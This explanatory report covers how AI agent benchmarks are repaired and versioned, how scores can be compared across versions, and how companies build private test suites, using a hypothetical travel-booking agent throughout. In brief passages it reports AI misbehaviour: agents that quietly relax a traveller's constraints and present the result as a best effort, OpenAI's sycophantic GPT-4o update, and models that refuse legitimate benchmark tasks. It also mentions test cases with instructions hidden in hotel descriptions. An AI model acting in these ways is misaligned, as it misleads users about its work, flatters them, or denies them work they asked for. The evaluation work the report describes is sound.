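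Cuadron and colleagues point out that τ²-bench added a telecom domain but kept the old airline and retail tasks, so these faults remained. Sierra added their corrections and other users' fixes to the official benchmark in *𝜏³-Bench*. According to Sierra's *τ-Bench* repository, there are more than 75 fixes. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard dropped tasks instead of rewriting them. Of the 50 original tasks, 24 have known problems, according to its page *τ-bench (airline, original)*. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26, so each task is worth almost four percentage points. A score labelled "τ-bench airline" can now come from at least four different sets of tasks.

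Repairs can also lower scores. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) rescored the saved runs of four agents on 30 tasks after correcting how the benchmark judged the final state. The overall pass rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The agents' scores fell by different amounts, from 24.0 to 33.6 points, which put a different agent in first place, but its 1.2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

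ServiceNow's researchers reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks. *WebArena Verified* reports that they clarified ambiguous instructions, replaced loose text matching with comparisons that handle dates and currencies, and reduced wrongful failures by about 11% for the one agent they measured. Some passes also became failures. When a task asked for a piece of data, the original grader could pass an agent that only opened the right page, but the new grader requires the data. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the new grader works from a saved record of the browser's traffic and the agent's final answer. A developer who keeps those two files can re-mark old runs whenever the grader changes, without paying for new ones.

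Other teams make their own repairs to WebArena. The developers of *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 tasks and changed parts of the grading before they reported their agent's results. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) used the revised instructions from WebArena Verified but kept the original style of grading for many tasks, because the new grader requires browser traffic and its function-calling agent does not produce any. It also removed some tasks as unusable. Each of these choices is reasonable, but the resulting scores come from different tests. Even the official "Hard" subset of WebArena Verified has 137 tasks in the benchmark's paper and 258 in ServiceNow's documentation.

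*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) is a good model for a team that has to make its own corrections, because it publishes the original score beside the corrected one. Reviewers changed a failure to a success only when they had evidence that the agent had done the task, and they recorded the rule they applied. They used this procedure only on failures, so it can raise a score but never lower it. A team that copies it should also review a sample of passes.

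XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems in the OSWorld benchmark. Some websites had started to block automated visitors, and one had removed the download button that a task depended on. For reservation tasks, the team extended the booking window from four months to at least eight, so these tasks will eventually need repair again.

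XLANG Lab says its update mostly changed the benchmark's graders, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. Epoch AI, an outside reviewer, found that the update also changed most of the task instructions. Another 10% of instructions have changed since the update, and about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors when Epoch AI reviewed them. If Epoch AI is right about the instructions, the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

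No controlled comparison shows how much the repairs changed OSWorld scores. *GTA1* (2025) reports 45.2% for its agent with the model o3 on the original version, and XLANG Lab measured 53.1% for GTA1 with o3 on the corrected one. XLANG Lab had also moved the tests to cloud servers and may have used a different size of GTA1, so the difference of about 8 points can't be attributed to the repairs alone. It can also be hard to tell which version a score comes from, because XLANG Lab put the corrected tasks in the same place as the originals and many people still call both OSWorld.

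In June 2026 XLANG Lab replaced OSWorld with OSWorld 2.0 rather than repairing it again. The new version has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI, whereas most of the original tasks take a few minutes. Scores on the two versions can't be compared, so an agent that scores 40% on the new one isn't necessarily less capable than one that scored 60% on the old.

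### Adding new abilities

BFCL, the function-calling benchmark on the travel agent's list to watch, has been extended over time. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the best models already did very well on single calls but still had difficulty with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results. Each new version of the benchmark focused more on those weaknesses.

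The first version asks for one or more function calls per request, and includes requests that no available function can handle. The second adds functions and requests that real users contributed. The third adds multi-turn conversations, in which the user may leave out a value or the agent may lack a function it needs. After each turn, the grader compares the state of the system with the correct one. The fourth adds web search and memory.

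The table uses the number of tasks of each kind in version 4, as listed in *BFCL-v4*, from the documentation for the EvalScope testing toolkit. The success rates are for a hypothetical travel agent that stays the same throughout, and every task has equal weight.

| Version | What it added | Tasks of this kind | Agent's success on them | Agent's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single requests written by experts | 1,390 | 90% | 90% |
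| 2 | Single requests from users | 2,251 | 80% | 84% |
| 3 | Conversations of several turns | 800 | 50% | 78% |
| 4 | Web search and memory | 665 | 30% | 72% |

The agent's total drops by 18 points although the agent hasn't changed. A newer agent that scores 80% on version 4 would be much better than this one, but it would look worse if its score were compared with this one's 90% on version 1. The total also depends on the weighting. If the benchmark weighted the four groups equally, the same agent would score 63% on version 4.

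The tasks are also less varied than the counts make them look. The 665 tasks in the last row include 155 memory tasks that each appear three times, once for each way of storing memories, and 100 search questions that each appear twice.

A developer can avoid most of this trouble by ignoring the total score and comparing scores on the conversation tasks, which matter most for an agent that has to ask a traveller for her return date. Those scores remain comparable between versions 3 and 4 as long as neither the tasks nor the grader changed.

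Sierra's latest release both corrects old tasks and adds new ones, which makes the total score even harder to interpret. The corrected airline tasks should raise an agent's score, and the new banking tasks will probably lower it. In banking, the agent has to find the right policy among 698 documents, and Sierra reports that the best model at release, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of tasks. When the researchers gave it the exact documents it needed, it still succeeded on only about 40%. The release also adds phone calls with background noise and interruptions, which companies can skip if their agents only use text.

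### Refreshing tasks on a schedule

A refresh gives a benchmark new tasks of the same type. LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, and LiveBench, which covers several subjects, continuously add new problems so that the problems are less likely to have appeared in models' training data. The developer of a travel-booking benchmark could likewise release a hundred new trips every quarter, with newly invented airlines and fares.

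Each batch is in effect a new exam, and one exam may be easier than another. Suppose a new model scores 70% on the spring tasks and 58% on the autumn tasks. The autumn tasks may be harder, or the model may have seen the spring ones in training. An older model can help to separate the two explanations, if its training ended before either batch came out:

| | Spring tasks | Autumn tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
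| Older model, trained before both | 50% | 47% | −3 points |
| New model, trained after spring | 70% | 58% | −12 points |

The older model cannot have memorised either batch, so its 3-point drop estimates how much harder the autumn tasks are. That leaves about 9 points of the new model's drop unexplained, and contamination is a likely cause. The method assumes that the harder tasks lowered both models' scores by about the same number of points, which won't be exactly true. Both batches must also be large enough that sampling error is small compared with the result.

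New tasks guard against memorized answers, but they can be as faulty as old ones. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *Benchmarks as Software* that introducing new tasks doesn't fix those that break after release, for instance because a website or software package has changed. They recommend continuous maintenance, and the Terminal-Bench team now works that way. For version 4.0, the team fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two were too easy, two had public solutions, two led models to refuse, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. A task counted as too easy only if every model in the latest generation solved it in all five attempts.

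Removing easy tasks lowers scores without any change in the agents. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and the maintainers drop ten that everyone passes, its score falls from 80% to 78% (70 of 90). Removing tasks that models refuse raises the score of any model that refused them and hides the refusals. A travel company that cares whether the agent turns away legitimate customers should count refusals before it adopts the shorter list.

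Maintainers can automate much of the search for faults. Buchanan and colleagues had one agent gather evidence about each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a second propose a diagnosis and a repair, and a third challenge the result. People decided what to change. According to the final list of repairs, 57% of the tasks the agents flagged needed repair, and the agents flagged 71% of all the tasks that did. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because it had helped to produce the list. In a separate trial on 34 tasks from another collection, people confirmed faults in 12 of the 14 tasks the method flagged but also found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

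Cheaper models did not reliably recognise tasks that had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed. Rerunning each task's reference solution works better, so a travel company should do this before each round of testing.

### Running the same agents on both versions

To find out how much of a change in score comes from the benchmark, a developer has to run at least one agent on both versions. Suppose the travel agent in use scored 70% on the old version of a booking benchmark last spring. A new agent scores 79% on the revised version, and the developer then runs the agent in use on the revised version too:

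| | Old version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in use | 70% | 76% |
| New agent | Not run | 79% |

Of the apparent gain of 9 points, 6 come from the revision and 3 from the new agent. Those 3 points could also be due to chance, so the developer should compare the two agents task by task on the revised version. The agent in use must have the same model, prompt and harness as last spring. If the model's provider has withdrawn it, the developer can no longer connect scores on the old version to scores on the revised one, so it makes sense to run this comparison soon after a revision comes out.

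When a revision changes only some of a benchmark's tasks, the unchanged tasks serve as a check. If an agent's score on them differs between runs before and after the revision by more than sampling error, something other than the repairs has changed, such as the hardware or the simulated customer.

With many agents, researchers can fit a line that converts old scores into new ones. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. The line that fits best is:

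score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scored 60% on the old version should therefore score about 64.5% on the new one. The agents' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places.

The line is much less reliable for a single agent. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points, the largest rise in the release notes from Terminal-Bench (2026), which put it more than 7 points above the line and moved it up three places. The two weakest agents lost points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mainly helped agents that could already do hard tasks but had been failing because of faults in the tasks. Five tasks whose graders had been rejecting valid solutions accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates among the repaired tasks.

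A line fitted to only a few agents' scores is even less reliable. Suppose four agents score 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on an old benchmark and 42%, 56%, 62% and 76% on the new one. For an agent that scored 65% on the old version, the fitted line predicts 70% on the new one, but the 95% prediction interval runs from about 57% to 83%, which is too wide to choose between agents. Converted scores are good enough for drawing a long-run trend, but anyone choosing between two agents with similar scores should run both on the current version.

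Converting scores between the old and new versions of a benchmark makes no sense when the new version tests a different ability. A developer could fit a line to agents' scores on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, but it would only describe how well scores on short tasks predict scores on long ones for the agents in the sample.

### What to report with a score

A reader can't make any of these comparisons unless the report on each test run identifies exactly what the agents were tested on. The name "WebArena Verified" or "OSWorld" isn't enough, because both benchmarks have changed over time.

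A benchmark's version has to cover more than the list of tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that benchmark developers version tasks, environments and graders together. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) does this with a short file for each official release that fixes the versions of the tasks, websites, benchmark code and operating-system image. Its developers create a new file for each correction, leave the old one unchanged, and treat results as comparable only within one release. ServiceNow's grader records the version in every result, along with checksums, which are short codes that change if anyone edits the tasks or the grader.

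The report should also include the dates of the trials and grading, the harness version, and the time and token limits. When Buchanan and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 up to 32 times the standard time, most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses disappeared.

Finally, the report should list every task that the team left out and say why. *Web$hell* (2026), for example, ran 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified and explains that the other 23 required a copy of Wikipedia that the team could not download. An agent that passes 60% of the 789 would score between 58% and 61% on the full set, so the omission hardly matters.

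A complete entry for the travel agent might read: "We ran the airline tasks from τ³-bench (release and checksum attached) on 1 and 2 December 2026 in our production harness, version 3.4, with two minutes per reply and four trials per task. We excluded two of the 50 tasks because their reference solutions failed. The agent passed 81% of trials on the remaining 48, or 78% if the excluded tasks count as failures." With this detail, the company can tell next year whether it has to rerun the agent, regrade the saved trials or reuse the score.

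## Building a private test suite and deciding when to change it

No public benchmark contains a travel company's refund policy, its booking tools or the mistakes its agent made last week. To test how its agent handles these, the company needs a private test suite, a collection of tasks that it writes and maintains itself. Surveys suggest that many companies deploy agents with a rudimentary suite or none at all.

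### How companies test their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results use the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the agent. The other five built their own, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

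In the survey, 74% of respondents said people check the agent's outputs, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question, and they could choose several methods, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that 74% of these agents depend primarily on human evaluation. Some of this checking is also part of normal operation, as when an agent suggests a repair to a company's systems and an engineer decides whether to carry it out.

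The interviewed teams had practical reasons for not using formal benchmarks. Regulated fields have little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. One team adapts its agent to each client's tools and local way of speaking, so no standard set of tasks would fit. Feedback can also arrive late. A mistake by an AI agent working in insurance may be discovered only through a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment. Coding agents are an exception, because a compiler and a set of tests can check their work immediately.

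In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 27 AI product companies whether they were confident that each model update or prompt change had improved their product. Seventeen (63%) had low confidence, two had none, seven had high confidence, and one did not yet update often enough to say. Seven companies had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and only three had structured test data with automated grading. At 19 of the 27, developers did the testing as a side task. All 27 had links to one startup accelerator, and another 23 invited companies did not reply, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

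LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey, found more testing. In late 2025, 52% of its 1,340 respondents ran tests on prepared test sets, and 89% had some way of observing what their agents did. LangChain sells tools for testing and observing agents, so its respondents are probably more interested in testing than most. A test set can also be a handful of saved prompts, which Pan and colleagues might not have counted.

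Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* and found that some teams collected test results but couldn't use them to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document retrieval or the model had caused a failure. A travel company can narrow down the cause by changing one part at a time. If its agent passes 70% of refund tasks normally and 92% when testers give it the right page of the refund policy, most of the failures come from finding the page, so the company may want to improve retrieval before buying a better model.

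### Turning failures into tasks

Anthropic recommends building a suite in roughly this order:

1. Collect 20 to 50 tasks. Start with whatever the team already checks by hand before a release, then go through the bug tracker and the support queue, taking the failures that hurt users most.
2. Write clear tasks with reference solutions, including cases where the agent should not act.
3. Run the trials in a clean environment, and read trajectories to check the grading.
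4. Keep capability tests apart from regression tests, and move tasks from the first group to the second as the agent masters them.
5. Give the suite an owner, and let the people who know the customers contribute tasks.

Suppose a traveller complains that the agent booked her hotel from 12 May, when her flight left, instead of 13 May, when it landed. The developer rebuilds the request in the sandbox with an invented name and records the correct final state, a hotel booking that starts on 13 May. The current agent should fail this task in at least some trials. If it never does, the rebuilt task probably leaves out whatever caused the mistake. The developer then adds a similar request with a daytime flight that leaves and lands on 12 May, because otherwise an agent that always books the hotel for the day after departure would pass.

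While working on web search in its Claude app, Anthropic learned to test both when the model should search and when it shouldn't. Testing only whether the model searches when it should can lead to a model that searches for almost everything. So the team also wrote questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes. For a travel agent, the cases where it should not act include requests that no flight can satisfy. Lu and colleagues found that most agents, given a purchasing problem with no valid solution, relaxed a constraint without saying so and presented the result as a best effort. A travel agent that did this could book a flight with a stop for someone who had asked for a direct one.

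A suite drawn only from reported failures is a poor guide to average performance, since it has too many unusual requests and none of the mistakes customers failed to notice. The developer should therefore add ordinary bookings. Talking to the people who do the work also reveals rules that nobody wrote down. Lu and colleagues spent about a month with each company whose work they turned into benchmark tasks. One company said it needed to convert Word documents to a data format, but the meetings showed that this involved four layers of reasoning, including working out which rules triggered which entries. The tasks then went through three or four rounds of corrections.

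### Moving a task to the regression suite

Capability tests measure whether the agent can do new things, so their pass rate should start low. Regression tests check whether it can still do what it did before, so it should pass them nearly every time. A capability test such as rebooking a five-city trip after a cancellation might start with a 10% pass rate. Once the agent nearly always succeeds, the task no longer helps the developer improve the agent, but it can serve as a regression test because a later failure would be a useful warning.

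Anthropic doesn't give an exact pass rate for the move. Five passes in a row are too few, because an agent with an 80% chance of passing each trial would manage that about a third of the time. It would pass 20 in a row only about 1% of the time, so 20 is a safer standard for tasks that are cheap to run.

A task in the regression suite can fail even when nothing has broken. If an agent passes each of 100 tasks 99% of the time, 63% of runs of the full suite will contain at least one failure. A team that blocks every release on one failure will soon start ignoring the suite. The team can instead rerun the failed task ten times and require at least nine passes. A task that the agent still passes 99% of the time will almost always meet that standard, while one that has dropped to 50% will meet it about 1% of the time.

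### What a private suite misses

Even a company with a large suite can ship a worse product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026:

- The company lowered the default reasoning effort because users were complaining of long delays. Its tests showed slightly lower quality and much faster replies, which it considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change about a month later.
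- A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own use of the product.
- A new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of testing found no harm, but a broader set of tests, run after users complained, included one that showed a 3% drop.

A bigger suite would have helped most with the last of these. A suite of 40 tasks would have little chance of detecting a 3% drop, since each task is worth 2.5 points. Catching the bug required a test in which a user leaves a session and returns. Travellers often do this, so the travel agent's suite should include a customer who breaks for lunch before approving a fare. For reasoning effort, the tests correctly measured the loss of quality, but the company misjudged what its users would prefer.

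Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the agent's standing instructions. If a change might lower quality, Anthropic also rolls it out gradually and gives it a soak period of limited use before everyone receives it. Other companies have similar trouble. VentureBeat reports that within a year, half of the organisations it surveyed had released an agent or a language-model feature that passed their internal tests and then failed when customers used it.

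For this reason, Anthropic recommends combining tests with several other sources of evidence:

| Method | What a travel company can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Private suite | Whether a change breaks known tasks, before any customer is affected | Situations that nobody thought to include |
| Production monitoring | How often real bookings end in an error, a refund or a call to staff | Wrong bookings that nobody has noticed |
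| A/B test | Whether a new version causes better results than the old one | Harms outside the chosen measures, and the reason for a difference |
| User feedback | Problems that the developer didn't expect | Most customers, who never report anything |
| Reading trajectories | How a particular booking went wrong | How common the problem is |

Monitoring works best where the company can check the answer itself. Without waiting for a complaint, it can compare every amount charged with the amount the traveller approved, but it has no similar way to check whether she would have preferred another hotel.

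In an A/B test, the company assigns customers to the old or new version at random, so a difference in results is probably due to the version rather than to the season or the type of customer. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completed bookings from 80% to 82%, the company needs about 6,000 attempts with each version, which takes more than five weeks at a total of 10,000 attempts a month.

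An A/B test can also reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its prepared tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but none of the tests before release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and their impressions were the only check that hinted at the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway, began withdrawing it within days and later called the release a mistake. Van der Maden and colleagues defend such informal "vibe checks" as a reasonable response to unpredictable models. The travel company could sensibly turn a tester's unease into a few test tasks before deciding whether to overrule it.

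### What public benchmarks still offer

Public benchmarks have three advantages over a private suite. First, outsiders can compare scores from different companies if the versions and harnesses match. A travel company's claim to pass 90% of its own private tasks means little to an airline considering the agent. Second, people outside the team look for errors in public tasks, as they did with τ-bench's answer keys, while a wrong answer key in a private suite can go unnoticed until someone on the team happens to read it. Third, the tasks are already written.

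Teams build private suites so that the tasks fit their own work, stay secret and stay current. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, traces finished code back to the request that produced it. This gives the company a realistic task and a known solution. Jain says that the suite's ranking of models matches the results of live use better than public benchmarks do. A private suite needs this kind of evidence, but the article doesn't quantify the match. The tasks also come from Cursor's own engineers, who may ask for different things than its customers do.

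Private material can end up in a model's training data by accident. Cursor warns that Grok 4.5's training data included an old copy of Cursor's codebase, which gives the model an advantage of unknown size on version 3.2 of the suite. A travel company runs a similar risk if it sends its test tasks to a model provider that may train on them.

Changing the tasks in a test suite makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Cursor added longer problems in version 4.0 of its benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting scored 46.6%, down from 70.0% on version 3.2. The six models tested on both versions dropped by 23 to 28 points at their highest settings, but only two of them swapped places in the ranking. The gap between the best and worst of the six grew from 14 points to 19, so the new tasks separate these models somewhat better.

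Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) advises developers to shortlist models with public benchmarks and choose among them with their own tests. This is good advice, but the five to ten scenarios it suggests starting with are better suited to debugging than to choosing a model, because one model could easily lead by one or two scenarios by chance.

### The travel agent in three stages

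The first shortlist for the travel agent was WebVoyager and ComplexFuncBench. Suppose the company has since decided that its agent will talk to travellers and call booking functions but won't click through web pages. That removes WebVoyager from the shortlist. The thresholds below are illustrative, because the right ones depend on how serious a mistake would be and how often a person checks the work.

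In the first stage, the agent searches and books in a sandbox with invented flights and money.

| Search and booking in a sandbox | |
|---|---|
| Public benchmark | The airline tasks in τ³-bench, with ComplexFuncBench to find badly formed calls |
| Private tests | 40 tasks: 25 bookings, 5 cancellations and 10 requests where the agent should ask a question or decline |
| Score | Average success over four trials per task |
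| Pass threshold (illustrative) | On τ³-bench, within 15 points of the best candidate model; on the private tests, 80% |
| Event that prompts a new choice | The company plans to give the agent a real payment card |

Mistakes have no consequences here, so the threshold can be low. The company mainly wants to choose a model and find weaknesses. The public threshold is loose because there are only 50 airline tasks.

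In the second stage, the agent spends customers' money.

| Live payments | |
|---|---|
| Public benchmark | CRM-Agent-Bench, whose customer-service tasks include forbidden actions |
| Private tests | 60 payment tasks, including fares that rise, travellers who say no, duplicate charges and instructions hidden in hotel descriptions; also the regression suite from the first stage |
| Score | Completion under policy, with unapproved payments counted separately; pass^5, the chance that five trials all succeed, for the ten most common bookings |
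| Pass threshold (illustrative) | 95% completion under policy, no unapproved payment in 300 trials, and 90% on pass^5 |
| Event that prompts a new choice | Any unapproved payment, a higher spending limit or the start of customer profiles |

Even after 300 trials without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 1%, and with five trials per task, those trials cover only 60 situations. The company should therefore add a safeguard outside the model, such as software that blocks any charge above the approved amount. Pan and colleagues found that teams with agents in production commonly use such safeguards, limiting what the agent can access and requiring a person's approval at critical steps. In their survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The travel company could have staff approve the first few hundred payments, then let the agent pay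 without approval for 5% of customers before expanding to more.

In the third stage, the agent remembers returning customers.

| Remembered travellers | |
|---|---|
| Public benchmark | iPrefBench, to compare how well models use a history and ask about what it doesn't reveal |
| Private tests | 50 pairs of customers who make the same request but need different bookings; changed habits; trips booked for a colleague; attempts to learn about another customer's travel |
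| Score | Share of pairs with both bookings right, recall and precision of the agent's questions, and the privacy leakage rate |
| Pass threshold (illustrative) | 80% of pairs, 90% recall, 60% precision and no leak in 300 trials |
| Event that prompts a new choice | The agent begins to store a new kind of data, such as passport numbers or medical needs |

iPrefBench tests agents on phone apps, so its scores are only a rough guide for an agent that calls functions. The company also has to rerun every payment test with memory switched on. An agent that remembers a customer approving the last five fare increases may stop asking her about the sixth.

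### When to choose again

Rerunning the suite is routine, and the company should do it after every change to the model, prompt or tools. Choosing again takes more work, because the developer has to ask whether these are still the right tests. Seven events justify it:

| Event | Example | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The provider withdraws the current one | Run both models on the whole suite, then look for new abilities that it doesn't test |
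| New tool | The agent can book trains | Add tasks that need the tool and tasks where a flight is better |
| New permission | The agent may spend $500 without asking | Rewrite the approval tests around the new limit |
| New user group | The company starts serving business travellers | Have people from that group try the agent |
| New law | The rules on refunds change | Correct the answer keys, then rerun the agent |
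| Incident | The agent pays for a hotel twice | Turn the incident into a task and look for related gaps |
| Score near its ceiling | Every candidate model passes 97% of the tasks | Move mastered tasks to the regression suite and write harder ones |

A new model needs scrutiny even if it leads every public leaderboard. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, harnesses and tests become fitted to one model's behavior, so an upgrade can break a working agent. For this reason, one team kept older models running alongside the new ones. Microsoft warns that when managers make a team switch to the top-ranked model, nobody may connect the faults that follow with the switch.

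People's standards can also rise. Several companies that worked with Lu and colleagues began to expect more as agents improved, so work that passed at the start of the project might have failed by the end. If a travel company's staff start rejecting itineraries that the grader accepts, the rubric needs changing even if the agent and its tasks haven't changed.

Customers' requests can also shift gradually, with no event to draw attention to the shift. Cursor replaces tasks every few months to keep up with how developers use its agent. The travel company could compare its suite with its booking log every quarter. If changes to existing trips have grown from 20% of requests to 35% while the suite still has five cancellation tasks, its next tasks should cover trip changes.
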